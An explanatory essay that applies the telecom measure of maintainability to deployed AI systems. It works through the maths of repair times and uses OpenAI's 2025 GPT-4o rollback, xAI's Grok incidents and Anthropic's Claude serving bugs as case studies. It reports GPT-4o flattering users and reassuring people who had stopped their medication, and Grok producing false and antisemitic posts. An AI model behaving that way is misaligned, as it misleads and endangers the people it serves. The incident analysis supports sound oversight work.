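# Maintainability for AI systems: the probability of restoring a deployed system within a time limit after a safety failure

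## What maintainability means in telecommunications

In telecommunications, maintainability is the probability that maintainers can restore a failed item to a specified condition within a set time, using prescribed procedures and resources. AI companies face a similar task when a system they have released to the public begins to behave harmfully. It is unclear whether anyone can state such a probability for an AI system, because nobody fully understands how these systems behave and going back to an earlier version may not restore a known state. No published scheme seems to set such a figure, so an answer has to start from the telecom definition and test each part of it.

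### The definition and its parts

Federal Standard 1037C, a US government glossary of telecommunications terms, defines maintainability as a characteristic of an item's design and installation, expressed as a probability. The definition has five parts, and a maintainability figure means little unless all five are specified.

The item is whatever the maintainers treat as one unit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets telephone standards, published its vocabulary of maintenance in 1988, in the same volume as its *Network Grade of Service Parameters in ISDN*. The vocabulary uses the term "indenture level" for the depth at which a repair takes place, which may be a subsystem, a circuit board or a single component. Whether a repair is finished depends on the level. A technician who swaps a faulty board has restored the telephone exchange, but the board itself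 is still broken and goes to a repair centre.

The specified condition is the state to which the item must return. In telecom practice, the item must again be able to perform its required function within stated tolerances, and the technician confirms this with a test that ITU calls function check-out. The time limit is the *t* in the mathematics below. A contract might require crews to complete 95% of repairs within one hour.

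A maintainability figure assumes prescribed procedures and resources, so it applies only to a particular way of working. Reliability Analytics' *Maintainability*, a page on an engineering reference site, gives a military-style wording that also requires maintainers to have specified skill levels. An exchange with spare boards and a trained technician on site has a higher maintainability than the same exchange two hours' drive from either. Strictly, then, the figure describes the equipment together with its crew, manuals and spare parts. ITU tried to separate out the organisation's contribution, which it called maintenance support performance and measured through administrative and logistic delays.

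Several families of standards use the same idea. The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary* once covered dependability and the quality of telephone service in a single chapter. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) revised its terms in *Terms and definitions related to quality of service and network performance* (1994), which has since been superseded. US military handbooks supplied much of the arithmetic. IEC's *Dependability management* (2025), the current guide to maintainability, now applies to software and services as well as equipment, and has one table of example measures for hardware and another for software.

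"Maintainability" can also mean, more loosely, ease of maintenance. A NASA training text defines it both as the ease and rapidity of restoring a system and as the probability of restoring it within a specified downtime. Electropedia's *maintainability* (2024), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, now defines the general term as an ability, and a separate entry defines the measure as a probability. Software engineers also mostly use the looser sense when they call well-organised code maintainable because the next programmer can change it easily. That sense is useful, but it doesn't include a time limit. A company could build an AI system that its engineers find easy to modify and still not know how often they could correct a dangerous fault within a day.

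### When the clock starts

The published definitions start counting time at different moments. In Electropedia's *maintainability, &lt;measure&gt;* (2015), the probability applies to a maintenance action that started at time zero, so it excludes any time before the technician begins work. ITU's 1988 definition is narrower because it covers only an "active maintenance action", and ITU's active maintenance time excludes logistic delays such as waiting for a spare part.

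IALA's *Maintainability*, an entry from the 1970–1989 dictionary of the international association for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, uses a stricter definition that counts time from the moment the failure occurs. This makes sense for navigation, because a ship's captain who needs the light is affected by the whole time it is out, including any delay before the repair begins. Reliability Analytics likewise counts total downtime towards maintainability, and uses "repairability" for active repair time alone.

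An ITU diagram shows the stages that can separate the two starting points. Down time begins with undetected fault time, which lasts from the failure until someone recognises the fault. Administrative delay may follow, then logistic delay while specialists or parts travel. The technician then begins active repair, which consists of locating the fault, correcting it and checking the result, with pauses for auxiliary technical work. The newer diagram in Electropedia's *corrective maintenance time* (2024) adds a diagnosis stage between locating the fault and correcting it.

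IEC defines both measures, under different names. Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) runs from failure to restoration, but a note allows the count to begin at detection if nobody can determine when the failure happened. This exception is reasonable for a relay, but it means that the longer a fault goes unnoticed, and the less anyone knows about when it began, the more of the harmful period the record may omit.

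The abbreviation MTTR has suffered from the same confusion. Most engineers read it as mean time to repair, the average length of repairs. Electropedia's *mean time to restoration* (2015) uses MTTR for the new meaning and marks "mean time to repair" as deprecated, while Electropedia's *mean repair time* (2015) covers the average repair alone. In the data-storage industry, SNIA's *mean time to repair* keeps the old name but includes the time to notice the failure. IADC's *Mean Time to Repair*, an entry in the drilling industry's lexicon, reproduces an international standard's note that some oil and gas standards leave detection out because the time spent detecting a fault "is never known and cannot be collected". IADC's *Mean Time to Restoration* includes detection, the wait before the repair, the repair itself and the time before the component is ready for service. Two companies could therefore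 both report an MTTR of three hours when one had an incident that lasted three hours and the other had one that lasted three days.

### From repair times to a probability

Let T be the time that a restoration takes, counted from whichever starting point the analyst has chosen. T varies from one failure to the next, so it is a random variable. The maintainability function is its cumulative distribution:

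M(t) = P(T ≤ t)

M(4 hours) is the share of failures that maintainers repair within four hours, over a long run of similar failures. MTTR is the mean of T. A percentile limit is the time within which maintainers complete a given share of repairs. For example, the 95th percentile is the value of t at which M(t) reaches 0.95. Engineers often call it the maximum time to repair, which is misleading because one repair in twenty takes longer.

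The distribution of repair times depends on the type of repair. Reliability Analytics' *Maintainability Theory* assigns the normal distribution (a bell curve) to simple removals and replacements that always take about the same time. The exponential distribution fits repairs in which the technician tries equally likely substitutes, one at a time, until the fault disappears. Most repairs to electronic systems consist of several smaller tasks that differ in length and frequency. These repairs are usually modeled with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the repair time is normally distributed, so there are many short repairs and a long tail of slow ones.

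A lognormal distribution needs only two numbers: the median m, which half of repairs beat, and σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithms, which sets how widely the times spread. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the formulas are:

M(t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

mean = m × exp(σ²/2)

95th percentile = m × exp(1.645σ)

If repair times are lognormal with a median of 2 hours and a σ of 1, the probability that crews meet a four-hour limit is Φ(ln(4/2)) = Φ(0.69), or about 0.76. The mean repair time is 2 × 1.65, or 3.3 hours, and the 95th percentile is 2 × 5.18, or 10.4 hours. A manager who knows only the mean would probably not guess that one repair in twenty takes more than ten hours.

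Now suppose another crew has the same MTTR of 3.3 hours but much less variable repair times, with a σ of 0.25. Its 95th percentile is 4.8 hours. About one in twelve of the first crew's repairs lasts more than eight hours, compared with roughly one in eight thousand of the second crew's.

With the erratic crew, a long-running repair is also less likely to end soon than a new one. A new repair has a 76% chance of ending within four hours, but a repair that has already run for eight hours has only a 56% chance of ending within the next four, because the easy repairs have finished by then and the hard ones remain.

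Real maintenance records look much like this. Reliability Analytics analyzes 46 repair times for a ground electronic system, taken from an earlier edition of the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998). The fitted median is 1.93 hours, the mean 3.6 hours and the 95th percentile 12.1 hours. Two of the 46 repairs took 22 and 24.5 hours, and together they account for 28% of the total repair time.

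A second example from Reliability Analytics shows how the difference between a mean and a limit can cost money. A computer installation had 15 breakdowns and 1,200 minutes of downtime in a month, so its MTTR was 80 minutes. The supplier owed a penalty for any breakdown that lasted more than 100 minutes. Although the MTTR was below that limit, M(100) is only 0.714 under an exponential distribution, so the supplier should expect to pay for more than a quarter of the breakdowns.

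The probability changes just as sharply depending on whether the time limit runs from the failure or from the start of repair. If the crew with a median repair time of two hours always starts work three hours after the failure, its chance of finishing within four hours of starting is still 0.76. Its chance of finishing within four hours of the failure is only 0.24, because the delay leaves one hour for the repair.

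Some faults cannot be repaired. ITU defined repair coverage as the proportion of an item's faults that maintainers can remove. If coverage is 90% and the removable faults follow the distribution above, the chance of restoration within four hours drops from 0.76 to 0.68, and M(t) never rises above 0.9 however long the crew works. The mean restoration time over all faults is then infinite, but an organisation that averages only its finished repairs will still report 3.3 hours.

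Maintainability also feeds into availability, the share of time for which an item is fit for use. Over the long run, and under simplifying conditions such as constant failure and repair rates,

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. An item that fails every 1,000 hours on average and needs 3.3 hours of repair is available 99.67% of the time, which leaves about 29 hours of downtime a year. Adams (2016), in *Availability*, a short NASA note, separated three versions of the measure by what each counts as downtime. Inherent availability counts only unscheduled repair, achieved availability adds scheduled maintenance, and operational availability adds logistic and administrative delays on top. If the item in the example also waits 20 hours for parts at each failure, its availability falls to 97.7%, with no change to the equipment.

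An item that fails ten times as often as another and takes a tenth of the time to repair has the same availability. The two may be roughly equivalent for a telephone user, but they are not equivalent when each failure can injure someone.

### Why the definition suits telephone equipment

Engineers can predict repair times for telephone equipment before the first breakdown because it consists of replaceable parts and they know roughly how often each kind fails. Reliability Education's *MIL-HDBK-472 Maintainability Prediction*, a summary of a US military handbook, describes how engineers list the replaceable items, find the failure rate of each, and estimate how long it takes to isolate the fault, open the unit, exchange the part, reassemble, align and check. The predicted mean time to repair (MTTR) weights each part's repair time by its failure rate. If a power supply fails six times in a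 million hours and takes one hour to replace, and a line card fails twice in a million hours and takes five, the predicted MTTR is (6 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 8, or two hours. The calculation depends on the list of parts being complete and on each fault being confined to one part.

Engineers can also test whether a network is in its working state. One measure is how often the network cuts off a call before either party hangs up. ITU set a provisional objective of two to four such failures in every 10,000 one-minute calls on a typical international connection, and calculated how many test calls an operator would need to check it. Estimating a rate of three in 10,000 to within 40%, with 90% confidence, takes more than 56,000 calls, so ITU proposed 60,000. That is a lot of calls for a fairly rough estimate, but a telephone company can place them, the calls are much alike, and there is no dispute about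 whether a call was cut off.

Finally, similar repairs recur in large numbers. ITU's vocabulary describes a probability as the value a frequency approaches as someone repeats a test under reproducible conditions. A network with thousands of identical line cards comes close to providing such repeated tests. Buyers could also make maintainability a condition of acceptance. A US Department of Defense standard set out three phases in which suppliers would normally verify, demonstrate and evaluate it.

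Engineers in 1988 knew that repair records contain only the failures somebody noticed. The ITU used the term "fault masking" for a fault that nobody can recognise because a feature of the equipment or another fault conceals it, and "fault coverage" for the proportion of faults that anyone can recognise.

### What a deployed AI system consists of

Most of the AI systems in question are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The product people use combines this model with other parts, although the public often calls the whole product "the model". An operator can change most of the parts separately. A rollback, which means putting an earlier version or saved state back into use, may apply to any one of them.

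| Part | What it is | What remains after a rollback of this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set by training, that turn an input into an output | The current instructions, safeguards and memory, which the operator may have adjusted to suit the newer weights |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation | Any tendency in the weights that the faulty instructions brought out |
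| Safeguards | Filters and other checks on what goes into the model and what comes out | The behaviour that the safeguards exist to catch |
| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on computers and deliver the answers | Whatever users did with faulty answers they had already received |
| Stored memory | Notes and past exchanges that the system saves and reads again later | Changes that the system made anywhere outside its own memory |
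| Tools and permissions | Outside programs and accounts that the system may use, and the limits on that use | Messages sent, files deleted and payments made before the rollback |

The item in the telecom definition could be any row of this table or the whole system. As with the circuit board and the exchange, the choice determines when a repair counts as finished. An operator who puts back last month's weights has restored that part exactly, but the deployed system now combines old weights with the current prompt, current safeguards and whatever has been added to memory since, and that combination may never have been tested.

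The definition of failure also has to be restated for AI systems. A safety failure is behaviour that violates the developer's own stated requirements and harms people or property, or seriously risks doing so. A failed telephone line usually stops carrying calls, but an AI system may answer every request promptly during a safety failure. A monitor that checks only whether answers arrive would record 100% availability throughout.

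### Containment, rollback and verified restoration

Telephone engineers distinguish restoring service from repairing the fault. When a cable breaks, the operator reroutes traffic so that customers can talk again while the cable is still broken. ITU's *Maintenance Philosophy for Telecommunications Networks* (1988) lists system protection directly after failure detection in its phases of maintenance. ITU's Recommendation M.1385 treats temporary service restoration as one procedure, with the return to normal routing as a later step within it. A related recommendation, M.1375 (1996), has a separate heading for the tests that precede a return to service.

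For AI systems, the corresponding first step is containment, in which the operator stops or reduces the harm before anyone has repaired the fault, for example by switching off a feature. Rollback, a repair step, may come next, but completing it shows only that the earlier version is running. Verified restoration requires tests that confirm the system has returned to its reference state. The reference state includes both the condition the system is supposed to return to and the tests people use to recognise that condition. Engineers have defined "restored" in several ways even for ordinary equipment, and as recently as November 2025 the IEC's editors changed Electropedia's definition of *restoration* (2015) from an event to an activity.

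These moments can be hours or days apart. Suppose a health-advice assistant begins recommending unsafe doses at 9:00 on a Monday, after an update. The company notices at 15:00 and switches off all answers about medicines at 16:00. Engineers start the repair at 17:00 and have put the previous weights back by 20:00. Testers finish comparing the system with its reference state at noon on Wednesday.

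Containment took 7 hours from the failure, rollback took 11 and verified restoration took 51. Measured from the start of repair, rollback took 3 hours and verified restoration took 43. A company that wanted to look quick could truthfully publish only the 3-hour figure. If the limit were 24 hours, the incident would count as a success by rollback and a failure by verified restoration, whichever starting point the company used.

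The case also assumes that the tests gave a clear answer and that the unsafe advice did not come back the following week. For telephone equipment, engineers can usually make assumptions of that kind without much thought. The ones that an AI system puts in doubt are these:

- Someone can establish when the faulty behaviour began, and can tell the start of the repair from the investigation before it.
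- The fault lies in a part that engineers can identify and then correct or replace.
- The earlier version was itself in a known and acceptable condition, and putting it back undoes whatever went wrong, including changes outside the system.
- A test of practical length can distinguish a restored system from one that still has the fault.
- A repaired fault stays repaired, so that a recurrence is rare enough to count as a new failure.
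- Similar failures happen often enough, under procedures and resources that stay the same for long enough, to estimate a probability from the record.

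## Two chatbot rollbacks: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

In 2025 two companies had to reverse changes to chatbots that millions of people were using. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence), twice had to correct the instructions behind its chatbot Grok. Both companies published accounts with dates, so we can estimate how long each repair took and examine what it restored.

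### An update that flattered users

OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o with a new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company explained that it had wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive. Instead, the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

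Much of the flattery was merely irritating, and people on social media mocked it, but some was dangerous. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's written requirements for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the episode meets the definition of a safety failure. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare kind of bad answer would reach many of them.

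The fault lay in a combination of changes rather than in a single one that engineers could take out. OpenAI shapes its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal holding sycophancy in check. The company replaced the whole model before it had finished working out what went wrong, an approach that works well as long as the earlier version is sound.

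It is also hard to say when anyone detected the fault. Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The company then watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April, after the update had reached everyone, that the model was not behaving as it should.

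### One repair, two clocks

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI published the days of these events but few exact times, so most intervals can only be given as ranges.

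| Clock starts | Until the prompt change, late on Sunday 27 April | Until the end of the rollback, on Tuesday 29 April |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April, when the rollout began | 3 to 4 days | 4 to 6 days |
| Friday 25 April, when the rollout finished | 2 to 3 days | 3 to 5 days |
| Sunday 27 April, when OpenAI recognised the problem | Less than 1 day | 1 to 3 days |
| Monday 28 April, when the rollback began | Already done | About 1 day |

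If OpenAI had been required to restore the system within 48 hours, it would have met the limit counting from the start of repair, which took about 24 hours, but missed it counting from the failure. The exact times are missing, but even if the last users received the update at the very end of Friday and the rollback ended just after midnight on Tuesday morning, the failure lasted 72 hours for them. For users who received the update on Thursday, it lasted at least 96 hours.

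The published dates don't show whether OpenAI met the limit if time to restoration is counted from Sunday, when the company recognised the problem. But OpenAI knew when it had released the update, so the IEC's exception for failures of unknown date doesn't apply, and the count should start from the release.

The prompt change could count as containment or as the first step of the repair. Containment seems the better description, because the faulty model was still running. If the change was the first step of the repair, the repair lasted between 24 and 50 hours, and OpenAI might have missed a 48-hour limit even on the more generous clock.

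The start and end times of the incident are also slightly uncertain. OpenAI's May account first dates the update to 25 April, but its timeline later gives 24 April as the start of the rollout. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the later date and puts the rollback four days after the release. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying subscribers would follow. Goldman (2025), writing in *Fortune* on Thursday 1 May, dated the company's announcement of a full rollback to Wednesday morning. These reports could still fit a 24-hour rollback that began late on Monday, but free and paying users got the old version back at different times.

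### How much a system prompt can contain

A system prompt is only text, so an operator can replace it much faster than it can replace a model. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than further training. OpenAI changed the prompt on the same day that it recognised the problem, and said that this was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. The time to containment is therefore known to within a day or so. However, OpenAI published no measurement of how far sycophancy fell between Sunday night and the end of the rollback, so nobody outside the company knows how much harm the prompt change contained.

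It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept the new prompt after the rollback. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, described it as a temporary fix to cover the rollback, but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had rolled back the new version and "also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production". If the new prompt stayed, ChatGPT was running old weights under new instructions, a combination its users had not had before 24 April. That may well have been an improvement, but it would not have restored the whole system to an earlier state.

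A smaller complication is that rolling back the weights leaves users' saved memories in place. OpenAI had seen these memories make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What OpenAI put back

OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version with "more balanced behavior". The company had no figure to support this, because none of its pre-deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Engineers restored the model because it was a known version and users had not complained much about it.

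The absence of complaints is some evidence that the rollback fixed the problem. Hundreds of millions of people had used the earlier version without a comparable outcry, and most of them would probably have agreed that the rollback worked. But public complaints are a crude measure. A model could be noticeably less flattering than the April update and still encourage a delusional user, and few people would find out because such conversations are private.

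There were also reasons to doubt that the earlier version was sound. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. On the Sunday before the rollback, Altman blamed "recent updates", in the plural, CTV News reported. If an earlier update had contributed, removing only the latest one would have left part of the fault in place. Steven Adler, who used to work on testing at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the rollback had solved the problem and what sycophancy tests would have shown if the company had run them.

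When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy scores for GPT-4o and two GPT-5 models, based on their replies to the same set of messages, which resembled real use. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

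These numbers don't show whether the April rollback succeeded. OpenAI tested "the most recent" GPT-4o and did not state whether this was the version it had restored. More importantly, it gave no score for the update it had withdrawn. The rollback removed most of the problem if that update would have scored 0.6, but very little of it if the score would have been 0.16. The figures suggest that the GPT-4o of that summer was balanced only by comparison with the April update, since it scored nearly three times as high as its successor.

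*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbots through the interfaces that people use, found a similar ranking. ChatGPT was less sycophantic and pushed back more with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn with GPT-5. The auditors also reran 14 prompts from an older benchmark in early October 2025 through the API, the connection that software developers use, and compared the results with those from mid-August. GPT-4o's behaviour was about the same, but GPT-5's had completely reversed. Either the model had changed under the same name, or the test gave unstable results. If the model had changed, an operator that restores "the previous version" by name cannot assume that it knows how that version behaves. If the test was unstable, running it once after a rollback would not tell the operator much.

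Nobody can repeat the comparison in ChatGPT anymore. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred it and wanted more time to move their work. It later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-4o as still available to developers, but VentureBeat reported that chatgpt-4o-latest, a chat-only version, would leave the developer platform on 16 February. The size of the repair will stay unknown unless OpenAI has kept the April versions and chooses to test them.

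### Grok in May 2025

Grok replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it in a post. On 14 May 2025 it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) includes one such answer to a question about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

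The behaviour lasted "a few hours". The exact duration is unknown because xAI gave a start time but no end time. The start time is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time when California was on daylight time. xAI appears to have left Grok running throughout. In a statement covered in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said it had reversed the change, someone had bypassed its review process for prompts, and it would add more checks. It also began to publish Grok's prompts.

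A prompt has a much clearer reference state than a model, because engineers can compare the restored text with the old text character by character and be certain that they match. But matching text does not establish that the system will behave safely. Within days Grok was questioning how many Jews the Nazis had murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether this was related to the unauthorised change. If it was, the repair was incomplete; otherwise, the earlier prompt could already produce Holocaust denial, which would make it a poor state to restore.

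### Grok in July 2025

In the second and much worse incident, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had accidentally added old, discarded instructions to the ones Grok was using.

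xAI's staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. Containment therefore took 16 hours and 13 minutes from the failure. It took roughly three to nine hours from detection, if "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon. Other products that used Grok models stayed on. xAI tried lighter measures the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it was removing posts and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok published it. It also deleted a line from the public prompt that had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

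To find the cause, engineers removed instructions and observed how Grok's behaviour changed. Willison reproduced the three lines they found responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the user's post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they led the bot to echo any hatred already in a thread. Technicians isolate faulty components in a similar way, and it was possible here because the fault lay in a few lines of text. OpenAI could not isolate changes to GPT-4o this way once training had blended them into the model's weights.

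xAI then deleted the old instructions, reorganised the surrounding software and ran the bot on simulations of the posts and threads that had set it off. Replaying the inputs that caused a failure is a direct test of restoration, and OpenAI reported nothing similar for its rollback. xAI did not publish the results, though, so outsiders know only that the company was satisfied.

The time when the bot's public replies resumed is also missing. xAI's statement of 12 July begins by explaining where the bot had been, which suggests that public replies were off for up to about four days. Under a 24-hour limit, xAI would then pass on containing the harm but fail on restoring the service. The 16 hours repeated in most of the press coverage is how long the faulty update was active, not how long the repair took.

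xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Musk gave a different impression on the same day. In a post that the technology site Maginative reproduced, Musk complained of having spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, without success, because there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a related point in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025): language models learn from unfiltered text and do not precisely understand their prompts. The instructions themselves support this view. An order to match a user's tone would not make a bot praise Hitler unless its training had left it able and fairly ready to do so. Deleting the order removes one trigger and leaves that readiness in the weights.

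### Recurrence or new failure

Whether the July failure was a recurrence depends on how broadly one defines the cause. In May, someone changed Grok's prompt without permission and introduced one political topic. In July, a software update accidentally restored discarded instructions, and Grok produced antisemitic output. If the cause is the specific fault, these were separate failures, and xAI repaired the first within hours.

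But both faults were instructions that reached the live bot without adequate review. xAI had blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February 2025 too, when Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. On the broader definition, the same weakness caused three failures in about five months, and neither of the first two repairs removed it. The checks that xAI promised in May covered employees' edits to the prompt, and might not catch a change elsewhere in the software that added text to it.

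The broader definition seems more useful for judging xAI's repairs, because the company had presented its new checks as part of the remedy. The narrower one is better for judging how quickly its engineers can correct a bad prompt. Anyone reporting a maintainability figure would have to state which definition they used, since the same record can be counted as three successful repairs or one recurring fault.

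The "MechaHitler" name also returned in a third way. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme about the 8 July posts, and answered "MechaHitler". In a 15 July statement quoted by Willison, xAI said it had adjusted the prompts to prevent this. The visible failure was the same as a week earlier, but the immediate cause was new and existed only because the first failure had left traces on the web. Also on 15 July, xAI put the line about politically incorrect claims back into Grok's prompt, a week after removing it.

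Grok has had other failures since. In November 2025 it began praising Musk extravagantly in its answers, which Musk blamed on users manipulating the bot. From December, people used it to alter photographs of women and children to show them in underwear or bikinis. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could cause the harm but did not remove the fault. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within the next two days. The image failure concerned safeguards and had little in common with the prompt faults of 2025, so it is hard to call it a recurrence.

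### What the repairs left behind

Both companies could change a prompt within hours. Because prompts are so easy to change, they are also a source of failures. One employee or one careless update can alter everything a chatbot writes without changing the model the company tested. OpenAI took a day to replace its model's weights, which was a more thorough repair. Neither method helped people who had already used the faulty system.

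ChatGPT had answered users in private. A user it had praised for stopping their medication still had that answer after the rollback, and may already have acted on it. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident describe changes to its models, tests and release notes, but do not mention finding or contacting such users.

Grok's replies were public, so xAI could at least delete them, though there were probably a great many. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted 7.1 million posts requesting a reply from Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that it answered about 62% of requests over the following months. At that rate it would post around 420,000 replies in 16 hours. The July figure was probably lower, because xAI did not open the feature to all X users until August. Most of the replies would have been harmless, and half of those the researchers tracked had 20 or fewer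 views after two days. The worst July posts spread much further, as screenshots and jokes that xAI could not delete.

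## Faults in the software around Claude, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's language model Claude gave noticeably worse answers from August to September 2025 and again from March to April 2026. Users got garbled text, forgetful replies and weaker code. These were losses of quality, not safety failures, and Anthropic's accounts contain no sign of serious harm. The episodes are useful because Anthropic published unusually full repair records, in which it explained what it had changed, which tests had missed the problem and why the search for the cause was slow. OpenAI and xAI gave dates for their chatbot repairs but said much less about how they looked for the cause.

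The fault was outside Claude's weights in both periods, so Anthropic could not have repaired it by reinstalling the same weights.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and sells access both directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's own account, traced complaints about Claude to three bugs in the software that serves the model.

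Starting on 5 August, the routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to read much longer texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

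The corruption bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its Google chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The token-selection bug had a longer history. Claude writes by repeatedly choosing a token, a word or part of a word, from a list ranked by probability. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished from the list, and they added a workaround. They removed it on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The workaround had hidden this bug for about eight months, a clear case of what ITU called fault masking.

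Rolling back to the code of early August would restore the workaround, which would hide the deeper bug again without fixing it. Anthropic did roll back, but it also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly less efficient.

### Several dates for the end of one incident

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback until late in the month. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quoted an early notice from the company on 30 August. In it, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had been degraded for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, and blamed an update it had since withdrawn. Despite its precise times, the notice was an incomplete repair record, because the routing bug had by then been running for more than three weeks. That bug peaked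 the day after Willison's post.

Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows a similar history. On 9 September Anthropic listed two bugs as resolved, one on 4 September and one on 5 September. Three days later it found that the second, the token-selection bug, was also affecting an older model, Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September.

The routing fix was also slow to reach every server. Anthropic first deployed it on 4 September, 30 days after the failure. It finished installing the fix on its own platform on 16 September, after 42 days, and on Bedrock, the last platform, on 18 September, after 44 days. The repair time depends on which of these dates ends the count. The 30-day figure may be fair for most users, because few requests may have been misrouted after 4 September, but Anthropic did not publish the share that were.

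Engineers suspected a token-selection fault in Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it on that model after extensive investigation, so it may never have existed there. They sensibly rolled back the code anyway, but nobody can verify the repair, because a test that never detected the fault cannot confirm that it has gone.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products, but not developers who connected to the model directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes the complaints to three separate changes.

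On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, which controls how long Claude thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic changed the software to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour idle, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Because of a bug, the software kept deleting the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

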